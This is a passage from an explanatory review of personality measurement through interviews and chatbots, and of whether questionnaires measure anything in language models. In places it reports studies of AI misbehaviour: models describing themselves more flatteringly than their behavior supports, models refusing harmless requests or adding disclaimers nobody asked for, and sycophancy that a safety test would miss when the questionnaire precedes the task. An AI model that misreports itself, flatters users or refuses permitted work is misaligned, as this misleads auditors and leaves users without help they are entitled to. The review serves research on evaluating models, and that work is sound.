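| Grade average | .15 | .34 |
| Academic performance rated by fellow students | .01 | .24 |
| Helpful behavior at university, self-reported | .51 | .13 |

Faking made the interview a worse measure of personality but a better predictor of academic performance. Questionnaire traits explained 20% of the variance in the honest ratings and only 5% in the applicant ratings. Buehl and colleagues attribute the better prediction to the ability it takes to fake well. Students with higher cognitive ability, and those who were better at guessing what a question was meant to measure, improved their ratings slightly more.

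A 2007 study found that follow-up questions increase faking, according to Buehl and colleagues, though researchers once recommended them as a way to check suspicious answers. An applicant who has invented a story may also invent details when asked for them. Chatbots could have the same problem, since their ability to ask for an example is one of their main selling points.

Whether people fake more for a machine is unclear. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* found that applicants in video interviews embellished heavily for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them as highly as people who earnestly described having the same qualifications, while human raters generally scored them lower. Applicants exaggerated less when they were told how the AI would judge the interviews. *Do job candidates fake to AI* (2025) found that an AI interviewer also raised people's intention to fake, partly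 because of how well they thought it could detect lies. But Buehl and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which people inflated their grades less in a computerized interview than face to face.

People may also change the kind of impression they try to make. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports that applicants rated their own thinking as considerably more analytical when they expected a machine rather than a person to judge them. People talking to a Big Five chatbot might similarly hide anxiety or warmth, which would distort their scores without raising all of them.

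### Seventy-four managers and their supervisors

Liu trained models on interviews with 1,043 employees, then applied them to 74 full-time managers whose supervisors had rated their task performance, voluntary helpful behavior and harmful behavior at work. These ratings are a better outcome to test chatbot scores against than education or job title. The interview was also better suited to the purpose, because its questions were about behavior at work and targeted particular Big Five traits.

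Scores from the models that used everything a person had written were almost unrelated to the supervisors' ratings, whether Liu had trained the models on self-reports or on interviewers' ratings. Models that used only the answers relevant to each trait did slightly better, but the correlations were still low. The exact figures will not be public until July 2028, when the university's embargo on the thesis ends.

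Models trained on all the text gave consistent scores when Liu compared two halves of the interview, so random error can't be the main reason they failed to predict job performance. A more likely reason is that they separated the traits poorly. A score that mostly reflects a general impression has little chance of predicting who breaks rules and who helps colleagues.

Choosing a different training target wouldn't protect the scores from faking either. A model trained on self-reports learns to reproduce flattering self-descriptions, while one trained on interviewers' ratings learns what impresses interviewers, which Buehl's students showed people can deliberately do more of.

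Still, 74 managers are too few to rule out a useful relation. An observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −.23 to .23, which includes the correlations of .22 and .23 that Heimann and colleagues found for conscientiousness and agreeableness using human interviewers.

### Who reports the outcome

When participants report their own job performance, as in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, the questionnaire has an unfair advantage, which can be large. Suppose a trait and job performance truly correlate .20. In both questionnaire and chatbot scores, 80% of the variance comes from the trait, and in both self-ratings and supervisors' ratings of performance, 80% comes from actual performance. The remaining 20% is random error in the chatbot's and supervisors' scores, but in the questionnaire and self-ratings it is the same tendency to see oneself favorably,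 which is unrelated to the trait or to performance. The questionnaire would then correlate .36 with self-rated performance, and the chatbot .16. Both would correlate .16 with supervisors' ratings.

| | Correlation with self-rated performance | Correlation with supervisor-rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | .36 | .16 |
| Chatbot | .16 | .16 |

When people rate their own performance, the questionnaire appears to predict it more than twice as well as the chatbot does, even though the questionnaire is no better. Real chatbots have a smaller disadvantage, because people who see themselves favorably also tell flattering stories.

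Supervisors and colleagues avoid this problem, but they may like the same charming people that an interviewer likes, and they often disagree with each other. In the study by Buehl and colleagues, the reliability of a single fellow student's rating was only .32, which would shrink a true correlation of .30 to .17 even with a perfect personality score. Averaging ratings from several people would raise the reliability. Records such as attendance or sales don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only part of a job, and a salesperson's figures also depend on the territory.

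*Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* notes that real applicants may be more motivated than the students and paid volunteers on whom researchers usually build their models, and so may answer differently. The best test of a chatbot would therefore be to assess applicants while they are competing for a job, hide the scores from the people doing the hiring, and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. Such a study would need about 194 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20. It would need more if the employer had already rejected the applicants who seemed least conscientious, because the people left would differ less from one another.

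## Whether questionnaires work on language models

Personality questionnaires are an imperfect but well-tested standard for people, but researchers disagree about whether they measure anything in language models. A chatbot will readily rate how well "Leave my belongings around" describes it, even though it has no belongings, and the rating counts toward its conscientiousness score as a person's would. The dispute matters in practice because developers and auditors would like an easy way to predict how a model will behave.

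### What personality could mean for a model

The word "personality" can refer to a pattern that persists in a model's output whatever the prompt, such as a tendency to add warnings. It can also refer to a persona, which is a character the prompt tells the model to play, or to the impression the model makes on its users. A company might tell its support chatbot to be cheerful, while the underlying model tends to be cautious and customers find the chatbot cold. All three descriptions could be correct, and the chatbot's questionnaire answers might match none of them.

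In a language model, the closest equivalent to a human trait is a persistent pattern. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, list six features that define a trait in people. It is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, it distinguishes individuals, it influences behavior, and it summarizes that behavior usefully. After reviewing earlier studies, they conclude that language models do not fully meet any of the six.

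Their evidence is strongest against consistency across situations, since many studies found that a model's scores change with the prompt, the assigned persona or the conversation partner. They found too little research to decide whether scores are stable over time, so "not fully met" sometimes means only that nobody has shown that the requirement is met. People may not fully meet the consistency requirement either, if Mischel was right.

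### Who counts as a subject

Alpha, factor analysis and validity correlations describe differences among people. To find out whether extraverts talk more, a researcher needs many people who differ in both extraversion and talkativeness. A single model may not provide such differences. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questionnaire repeatedly and got the same answer to most items every time, even with settings that make the output more random.

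Researchers therefore have to create differences or look for them elsewhere. They can give one model many personas and treat each persona as a subject, vary settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), or compare many models and treat each model as a subject. Sühr and colleagues point out that the field has not settled whether a model is an individual or a population. The choice changes what a correlation means, as this invented example shows.

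| | Self-rated extraversion | Talkativeness in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, told to be quiet | 2 | 3 |
| Model A, told to be outgoing | 4 | 5 |
| Model B, told to be quiet | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, told to be outgoing | 5 | 3 |

Within each model, the persona with the higher self-rating talks more, so a study comparing personas within one model would find that the questionnaire works perfectly. But under the same instructions, Model B rates itself as more extraverted than Model A yet talks less, so a company using the questionnaire to choose the more talkative model would choose the wrong one.

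### Evidence that the scores are usable

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, argue that questionnaires produce reliable and valid scores when administered carefully. They tested 18 models. Each prompt combined one of 50 short biographies (of someone who likes to remodel homes, for example) with one of five introductions to the item and one of five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The model saw only one item at a time, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

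The results depended heavily on training. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, answered inconsistently. For a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. A model of the same family and size that was also trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) had average reliabilities in the mid to high .90s. For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated .90 on average.

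But the traits overlapped more than they do in people. For GPT-4o, the same-trait correlations exceeded the different-trait ones by .48 on average, so the different-trait correlations must have averaged about .42. Soto and John found an average of about .21 among people. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, the gap was below .40, the study's minimum for separating the traits.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared models' questionnaire scores with the personality expressed in their writing. The researchers wrote 2,250 prompts that each set a trait to one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Under each prompt, a model filled in the questionnaire and wrote social media posts, and a separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Across four models, these ratings correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research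 on people.

This comparison favors the models because the same instruction to adopt a persona shaped both their answers and their posts, while the people in the earlier research had no such instruction. The result does show that a questionnaire can check whether a model has adopted a persona. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the method the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. That validation covers only differences between prompts given to one model, not differences between models.

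### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues gave the IPIP-50 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of about a million people. They measured yea-saying with a figure they call agree bias:

*a* = (average of high-end items) − (average of low-end items after reversal).

A model that answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 on the first and, after reversal, 2 on the second, so its agree bias is 2. People's bias averaged close to zero, while the bias was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not extreme.

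In a second test, each model answered the BFI-2 under 100 personas. The answers did not fall into the five groups that human answers form, yet alpha was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2 when the models could see their previous answers. Personas that differ mainly in how positive they are would produce high alphas on all five scales. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha is not evidence of reliability if the answers lack the expected structure.

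The usual thresholds exaggerate this failure, because human answers miss them too. On one common index of fit, where .95 is acceptable, a statistical model that puts all 12 items of a trait on a single factor scored .79 for people and .78 for GPT-4. Dividing each trait into its three facets raised the fit to .90 for people but lowered it to .55 for GPT-4.

These models are now several generations old. Newer ones answer more consistently, at least when they have a persona to follow. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found average alphas of .79 to .86 for the Big Five across 11 models with personas, about the same as in people. The structural problem seems to have lasted longer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models failed to reproduce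 the human factor structure.

### Wording, order and conversation history

A personality score shouldn't depend on whether the answer options run from "agree" to "disagree" or the reverse. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed this as a minimum requirement for giving self-assessment tests to models. Contreras cites work by Gupta and colleagues showing that models' answers change with option order and paraphrasing. He also cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues finding that translated questionnaires were not equivalent, so a model's score in English may not be comparable with its score in another language.

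Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, measured how much models' answers vary, using more than two million answers, most of them from open-weight models. They shuffled the questions into 250 random orders and paraphrased each question 100 times. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Rewriting the questions to suit language models made no significant difference. Step-by-step reasoning generally increased the variation, apparently because the models' reasoning led to different answers on different runs.

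The variation of 0.3 is in answers to single questions, so Tosato and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. Averaging nine items reduces the variation to 0.1 if the errors on different questions are independent. For comparison, the BFI-2's retest correlation implies a random error of 0.34 points in a person's whole conscientiousness score, though the retest came eight weeks later. But shuffling could push several answers in the same direction, which would make the models' trait scores less steady than this calculation suggests.

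When the models could see their earlier questions and answers, the 19 with fewer than 50 billion parameters became much more variable, while the four larger ones became less variable. The abstract says that conversation history can increase variability but doesn't mention that it reduced variability in the larger models. The history consisted only of other questionnaire items, so the experiment doesn't show how scores change after a long conversation with a user.

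### Flattering answers

Models also tend to choose answers that make them look good. Salecha, in *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, compares the effect to an average person pretending to have a more desirable personality than 85% of the population, a shift of about one standard deviation. The likely cause is the last stage of training, in which people choose the responses they prefer.

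This flattering profile is fairly recent. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), while modern ones consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with human participants. Thirteen rated themselves more conscientious and less neurotic than the human average. GLM-5 gave itself 1.08 for neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.82 for people. The one exception, the smallest model, rated itself near the midpoint on every trait.

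A flattering score can still be accurate. Developers train chatbots to be patient and helpful, so a model that calls itself agreeable may be right. Checking this requires comparing the model's score with its behavior.

### Do the scores predict behavior?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then played a card game that measures risk-taking, took a test of implicit bias, and rated their confidence in their answers to factual questions. They also answered moral dilemmas before and after seeing a user's opposing opinion, and giving in to the user counted as sycophancy.

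About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links, significant or not, in the human direction.

The subjects in this study were repeated runs of the same model with different standard prompts and temperatures. If a model's agreeableness hardly differs between runs, it can't predict much. Under the formula for groups of similar people from the Facebook comparison, a correlation of .20 shrinks to .05 when the scores are a quarter as spread out. The study is therefore better evidence against using Big Five scores to explain why one model behaves differently from run to run than against using them to tell models apart.

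### Asking about the behavior itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, later tested whether Big Five questions are too broad to predict behavior. They used the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's actions follow from their intention to do that specific thing. That intention depends on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. An item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate about .47 with behavior, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

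The researchers asked 11 models specific questions about four tasks, either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. For each task, the table shows how answers to the type of question the researchers highlight correlated with behavior.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
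| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Without the implicit bias task, the average in the same conversation was .40, close to the human figure. The best Big Five correlations for the other three tasks were only .06 to .07. Some of the Big Five estimates are too imprecise to rule out links as weak as many of those in people. For example, the confidence interval for neuroticism and risk-taking ran from −.10 to .15. On the bias task, stronger intentions to sort words fairly went with more stereotyped answers, so an auditor would do better to ignore the self-report than to take it at face value.

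Separate conversations are the more realistic test, because an auditor's questionnaire won't be in the prompt when the model later talks to a customer. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation (.65 and .66). The correlation for sycophancy disappeared because answering the questionnaire had changed the behavior. Several models almost never gave in to the user right after the questionnaire, but did so 75 to 100% of the time without it. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation would have missed this sycophancy. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier but didn't restore the correlations.

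Even the high correlations should be read with some caution. Each model contributed about 54 observations, from 27 combinations of settings and two versions of the questionnaire. The two versions asked about contrasting policies, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring when uncertain, and the researchers adjusted the sign of the behavior score to match. A model that always favored and followed the same policy could therefore show a high correlation even if the settings made no difference. Its words and actions would really agree, but the correlation would rest on far fewer than 54 independent observations.

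### A questionnaire written for models

The Big Five may also be the wrong list of traits for a chatbot. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Each model counted as one subject, the closest equivalent to comparing people. Factor analysis produced five scales, all with an alpha of at least .93, and none clearly matched a Big Five trait.

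The models then responded to 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the same five characteristics, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Characteristic | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and ratings by models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
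| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

With only 25 models, each correlation in the first column is very imprecise. The average is more informative, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Unreliable ratings can't explain the result for guardedness, because human and language-model raters largely agreed on which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but the human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Even self-reported verbosity, the best of the five, correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

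Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with language models' ratings but only .18 with people's. A developer who used another model to check the self-reports could therefore conclude that they were accurate when users would disagree. Kocielnik and colleagues report that Zou and colleagues also found that chatbots' self-reports diverged from the impressions of people who talked to them.

Contreras's questionnaire didn't predict the results of a slightly different one, in which the models chose between responses to short scenarios instead of rating statements about the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. It is therefore unsurprising that such scores predict little about behavior in open conversation.

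### Tasks checked on people first

Yang and colleagues kept the human traits but tested their behavioral tasks on people before using them on models. Each of the 11 tasks targets one facet of a Big Five trait. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the response from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only tasks whose scores were significantly related to people's BFI-2 scores for the same facet. For whole traits, the correlations between people's task scores and BFI-2 scores were between .38 and .56.

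For each model, they calculated the gap between its questionnaire scores *K* and its task scores *D*:

*G* = average of (*K* − *D*)² over the five traits,

and averaged this over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445. Among the models, it was 0.283 for GPT-4o, 0.505 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.834 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. Newer and larger models were not generally more consistent, and within the Qwen3 family the gap grew with size.

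Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose self-ratings were all near the midpoint, had the smallest gap, 0.189. Yang and colleagues rightly warn against calling the small gap consistency.

As in the chatbot studies of people, correlations are a better test than close scores. Across the 14 models, the correlations calculated from published scores are .45 for conscientiousness, .08 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. Each is very imprecise, but their average of −.03 is close to Contreras's .09 and far below the figures for people on the same tasks. The two studies give almost the same result when each model counts as one subject, even though one used traits made for models and the other used human traits. One possible objection is that a task that reveals anxiety in a person may reveal something else in a model.

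### Personas do change behavior

Han and colleagues found that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy. Telling models to be self-controlled didn't reliably change their risk-taking either. The researchers concluded that personas change a model's self-reports much more than its behavior.

Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a different experiment, but their results also show that assigned personas did influence the models' decisions. They told models to score high (4) or low (2) on a trait. Self-reports missed these targets by 0.44 points on average, and behavior missed them by 0.59. A model that ignored the instructions would score the same in both cases and miss by at least 1 point on average, because the targets are 2 points apart. All 14 models did better than that.

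Other experiments also found that a model's personality affects its behavior. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that lowering a model's conscientiousness significantly worsened its results on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy, and on a test of general knowledge. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. Han's result may therefore be specific to the chosen tasks. For example, a model can be warm toward a user without changing its answer to a moral dilemma.

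Developers can also bring a model's behavior closer to its questionnaire answers. Yang and colleagues had models state their personality, identify which traits the situation involved and plan a consistent response before deciding. This reduced the average gap by 21%, and 12 of the 13 models improved. Because these steps change the behavior, a questionnaire score checked with them may be wrong when the same model answers customers without them.

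## How language models are assessed through dialogue

A model's ratings of itself are a poor guide to its behavior, so researchers have also tried open questions and conversations, with a separate rater scoring what the model writes. These methods are largely adapted from those used with people. The main difference is that the rater is often a language model too, and it may share the tested model's habits or recognize the character that model is playing.

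### Interviewing fictional characters

In *INCHARACTER*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) interviewed role-playing agents, which are language models instructed to act as a particular character. The 32 characters came mainly from popular fiction, such as *Harry Potter*, *The Big Bang Theory* and the video game *Genshin Impact*. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 and had a description of its character and samples of the character's dialogue. The researchers assessed the agents on 14 psychological scales, including the Big Five Inventory, a test of "dark" traits, and 16 Personalities, a popular test based on the Myers-Briggs types.

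Questionnaires work poorly for role-playing agents because the instruction to pick a number from 1 to 5 conflicts with the instruction to stay in character. InCharacter therefore uses a language model to rewrite each item as a question, which a researcher checks and the agent answers in its own words. Each question starts a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. For example, the item "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" becomes "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" That question is barely open-ended, and the interviewer never follows up, so the method is closer to a questionnaire with written answers than to the conversations that chatbots have held with people.

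The paper illustrates the procedure with Zhong Li, a character from *Genshin Impact*. When the agent playing him rates the item directly, it chooses 1 ("strongly disagree"). In the interview, it answers that art is everywhere in Liyue, where Zhong Li comes from, and that art helps people experience deeper emotions. A scoring model can then use one of two methods. In option conversion, it picks the questionnaire answer that best fits the reply, here a 5, which is then scored with the usual key. In expert rating, it reads several answers about openness together and scores the trait directly, here at 3.9.

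Wang and colleagues also tried a version of option conversion that names the trait in the answer options, such as "introverted" in place of "disagree". This probably helps because the scoring model no longer has to work out whether agreeing with an item means a high or a low score.

The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the scoring model. The first column of figures compares its scores with human scores for 100 cases per method. The other two show how often an agent and its character were both high or both low on a trait. The characters' traits come from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on them, and the researchers left out traits on which voters were split.

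| Method | Correlation with human scoring | Matches character, Big Five | Matches character, 16 Personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | – | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-report after reasoning | – | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Interview, option conversion | .60 | 64.3% | 75.5% |
| Interview, option conversion with traits named | .85 | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| Interview, expert rating | .93 | 76.6% | 80.7% |

The 80.7% reported in the abstract is for 16 Personalities. The best result on the Big Five was 76.6%, where guessing would get about half right. The interview with expert rating matched 31% of the characters on every trait, compared with 7% for self-report.

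Most of this improvement came from better scoring. On the Big Five, plain option conversion did barely better than self-report, even though the agents had answered in their own words. Expert rating also beat item-by-item scoring, whereas item-by-item scoring had a small advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma study of people.

Using these percentages to compare methods is a problem because they depend on how well the agent plays its character as well as how accurately the method measures personality. If an agent meant to play a recluse chats like a cheerful assistant, an accurate interview would find it extraverted, and the study would count that as an error. This probably happened with agents from the commercial service character.ai, which matched their characters on only 52% of Big Five traits. Wang and colleagues observed that these agents tended to please the user instead of reproducing the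 character. Comparing the interview's results with ratings by people who had talked to the agents, without knowing which characters they were meant to be, would show how well the interview measured the agents' actual behavior.

### An interview about the model's own writing

*LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory so that they are about what a model writes, in order to assess language models as themselves. One item on art, "has few artistic interests", became a question about how far the model shows "a limited range or depth" in responses on artistic and creative topics.

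Five people with experience in psychology reviewed the questions. One pointed out that "disorganized" usually describes a person's habits, so that item became a question about illogical answers. Another turned the item on having a forgiving nature into a question about staying kind to a rude user.

GPT-4-Turbo answered the art question by saying that it often showed a limited range because it felt more comfortable with what it knew. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, the AI rater, scores such answers from 1 ("Very Conservative") to 5 ("Very Open"). Zhong Li's agent expressed an opinion about art in character, but GPT-4-Turbo was describing its own habits, and the description may be wrong. Asking it for ten poems and checking how much they differ would be a better test of its range.

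LMLPA is therefore self-report, though Zheng and colleagues present it as an assessment of the model's language. It also keeps a hidden rating scale, since the prompt requires each answer to include "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never".

The written format seems to make answers steadier. When the researchers reversed the order of those five words, GPT-4-Turbo changed its choice on eight of the 44 questions. One change was from never being disrespectful to always being respectful, which means the same thing. After correcting for that, weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was .73. Reversing the scale on the ordinary questionnaire gave a kappa of only .40. The questionnaire test was harder, though, because reversing the scale changed what the numbers meant, while "often" means the same wherever it comes in a list.

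Zheng and colleagues instead compare the .40 with a kappa of .88, which they got by reversing the AI rater's scale. The .88 shows that the rater is consistent, but not that the model being assessed would answer consistently.

The agreement between the AI rater and people also needs some interpretation. Three human raters scored the same 44 answers, and GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated between .83 and .88 with theirs. The paper also reports intraclass correlations, which measure agreement within a group of raters, of .829 for a single rater and .951 for the average. These describe all four raters together. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the second figure from the first:

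4 × .829 / (1 + 3 × .829) ≈ .951.

The figure of .951 is the reliability of an average over three people and one program, so it doesn't apply to the program used alone, as it is in LMLPA.

To test the whole system, the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo 250 combinations of biography and personality. Alpha ranged from .87 for extraversion to .94 for openness. Although these alphas were high, the answers again did not show the Big Five structure and fell into four groups instead of five. Zheng and colleagues point out that some features of language relate to several traits. Frequent negative words, for example, go with high neuroticism, low conscientiousness and low extraversion.

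### Five hundred chatbots, one user each

InCharacter and LMLPA both put fixed questions to a model, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, had people use chatbots for a task and then judge the chatbots' personalities. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Each had five adjectives in its prompt that set one Big Five trait extremely high or extremely low, such as "extremely kind" for high agreeableness. The researchers drew adjectives at random ten times for each level of each trait, which gave 100 personalities, and combined these with five tasks to make 500 chatbots.

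The tasks were conducting a job interview, handling problems in public service, supporting someone with a personal concern, planning a trip and teaching a topic. Each chatbot completed its task with one human partner, who rated its personality on the 15-item BFI-2 and filled in a questionnaire about the experience. The chatbots also rated themselves on the 15-item BFI-2, the full BFI-2 and a 120-item IPIP questionnaire.

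The three self-reports agreed closely, with average correlations of .85 to .88. This is unsurprising, because a chatbot set to be "extremely kind" has those words in its prompt each time it answers. The self-reports agreed much less with users' ratings, as the last column of the table shows. The two columns of ratings give users' average scores, from 1 to 5, for the 50 chatbots set high and the 50 set low on each trait. The fourth column gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the setting and users' ratings across those 100 chatbots, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

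| Trait | Rating when set high | Rating when set low | Setting and users | Self-report and users, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 1.69 | about .8 | .58 |
| Neuroticism | 2.76 | 1.79 | about .5 | .33 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 3.27 | about .4 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.14 | 3.55 | about .3 | .24 |
| Openness | 3.75 | 3.29 | about .3 | .23 |

Users easily noticed when a chatbot was unkind, but had trouble telling an extremely conscientious chatbot from an extremely careless one. Even a questionnaire that reproduced the designers' settings perfectly would have correlated only about .3 with users' ratings of conscientiousness. Much of the apparent failure of self-report may therefore have arisen because the chatbots didn't express some traits, or because users couldn't see them in a session that took 10 to 15 minutes in all.

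The design also lowers the correlations in the last column. For example, only 100 of the 500 chatbots had any instructions about extraversion. The other 400 still had to rate themselves on it, and their answers may have reflected adjectives meant for other traits. A chatbot told to be extremely anxious might also call itself quiet, even if its user saw no sign of that. Self-reported traits did correlate more strongly with each other than user-rated traits did, with one exception.

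Even so, the questionnaire doesn't suit a company that wants to know how its chatbot comes across to users, because the self-reports predicted users' impressions poorly.

Zou and colleagues also found that the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to how much users liked the experience, with no correlation stronger than .17 in either direction. Users' ratings of the models' personalities were much more strongly related to it. In travel planning, perceived conscientiousness correlated .76 with the quality of the experience. But the same person gave both ratings, and someone who has just received a good itinerary is likely to rate both highly. It would be fairer to test whether a second user's personality ratings predict the first user's experience.

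### What several users per chatbot would show

One person's rating of a chatbot depends partly on that person. Contreras, whose questionnaire for language models predicted little of their behavior, also measured how well people agreed when they rated the same response. The reliability of a single rating was between .18 and .43, depending on the characteristic. If *ρ* is that reliability and *r*₁ is the correlation obtained with one rater per chatbot, averaging *n* raters should give

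*r*ₙ = *r*₁ √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

Suppose *ρ* was .30 in the 500-chatbot study. With ten users per chatbot, the correlation for extraversion would rise from .20 to .33, and the one for neuroticism from .33 to .54. With an unlimited number of users, they would reach .37 and .60. Noise from individual raters could therefore hide much of the agreement, but even if *ρ* were only .18, the correlation for extraversion would stay below .50 with unlimited users. For agreeableness, a *ρ* of .30 would imply a correlation above 1, so users' ratings of that trait must have been more reliable.

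Several ratings would also help explain each disagreement. If ten users all find a chatbot careless but its questionnaire score for conscientiousness is high, the score is a poor measure of how the chatbot comes across. If the users disagree with each other, the task may not reveal the trait, or the chatbot may treat people differently. Having some raters read the same transcript and others hold their own conversations would distinguish these explanations.

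A cheaper check would be to have a second user rate each of 100 of the 500 chatbots. The correlation between the two users' ratings would estimate *ρ*, and the researchers could use that estimate to correct their results. The estimate would be rough, since an observed correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .11 to .47.

In an earlier study, *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 165 people to rate 42 chats with XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft, and 42 with humans, with 10 to 20 raters per chat. Ratings of the same chat varied more for the chatbot than for humans on every trait except extraversion. Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that the chatbot's personality was unstable, but it shows only that the raters disagreed. XiaoIce is much older than today's models,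 but if the result still holds, a single rater is even less adequate for a chatbot than for a person.

However, more raters can't make up for too few conversations. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings per model, but the reliability of the models' average scores was only .31 to .62. If all 37 people had rated the same response, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a reliability of at least .89. But the ratings covered about a dozen responses per model, and a model that is cautious about medical advice may be bold about poetry. Averaging over more prompts would reduce this variation.

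### Seven models and seventy people

A study from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, compared models directly with people. According to the university's *Chatbots with personality?*, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff questioned seven models ten times each and 70 people once, all in German. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5. Both the models and the people filled in questionnaires, then wrote about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they typically behave under stress. Ten people and six chatbots then rated personality from the 140 resulting texts.

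The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the people's on every trait, particularly emotional stability. Unlike in Contreras's study, self-descriptions and outside judgments therefore agreed in direction. But the raters were judging what the models had written about themselves, and a flattering self-description should get a high score from a reader as well as from a scoring key. The result also concerns the average gap between models and people, whereas Contreras tested whether self-reports ranked models correctly.

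The raters' expectations may also have affected their ratings. The human raters correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, citing length and stilted or technical language. Someone who recognizes a text as a machine's may rate it as calm because they expect machines to be calm, regardless of how the text describes stress. The chatbot raters were right 67% of the time, although Gemma and Gemini did about as well as the average person.

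The 70 model texts also come from only seven models, so the study describes these seven much better than it describes language models in general.

Other recent work measures how models write but doesn't use the Big Five. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, released AA-PersonalityBench, which scores communication style from models' responses. Despite the name, its results don't show how extraverted or conscientious a model is.

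*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) scored leading models from the outside on 144 traits. It used Elo, the chess rating system, which turns the results of many pairwise comparisons into a ranking. All the models came out as systematic, methodical and analytical, and all suppressed traits such as remorsefulness and sycophancy.

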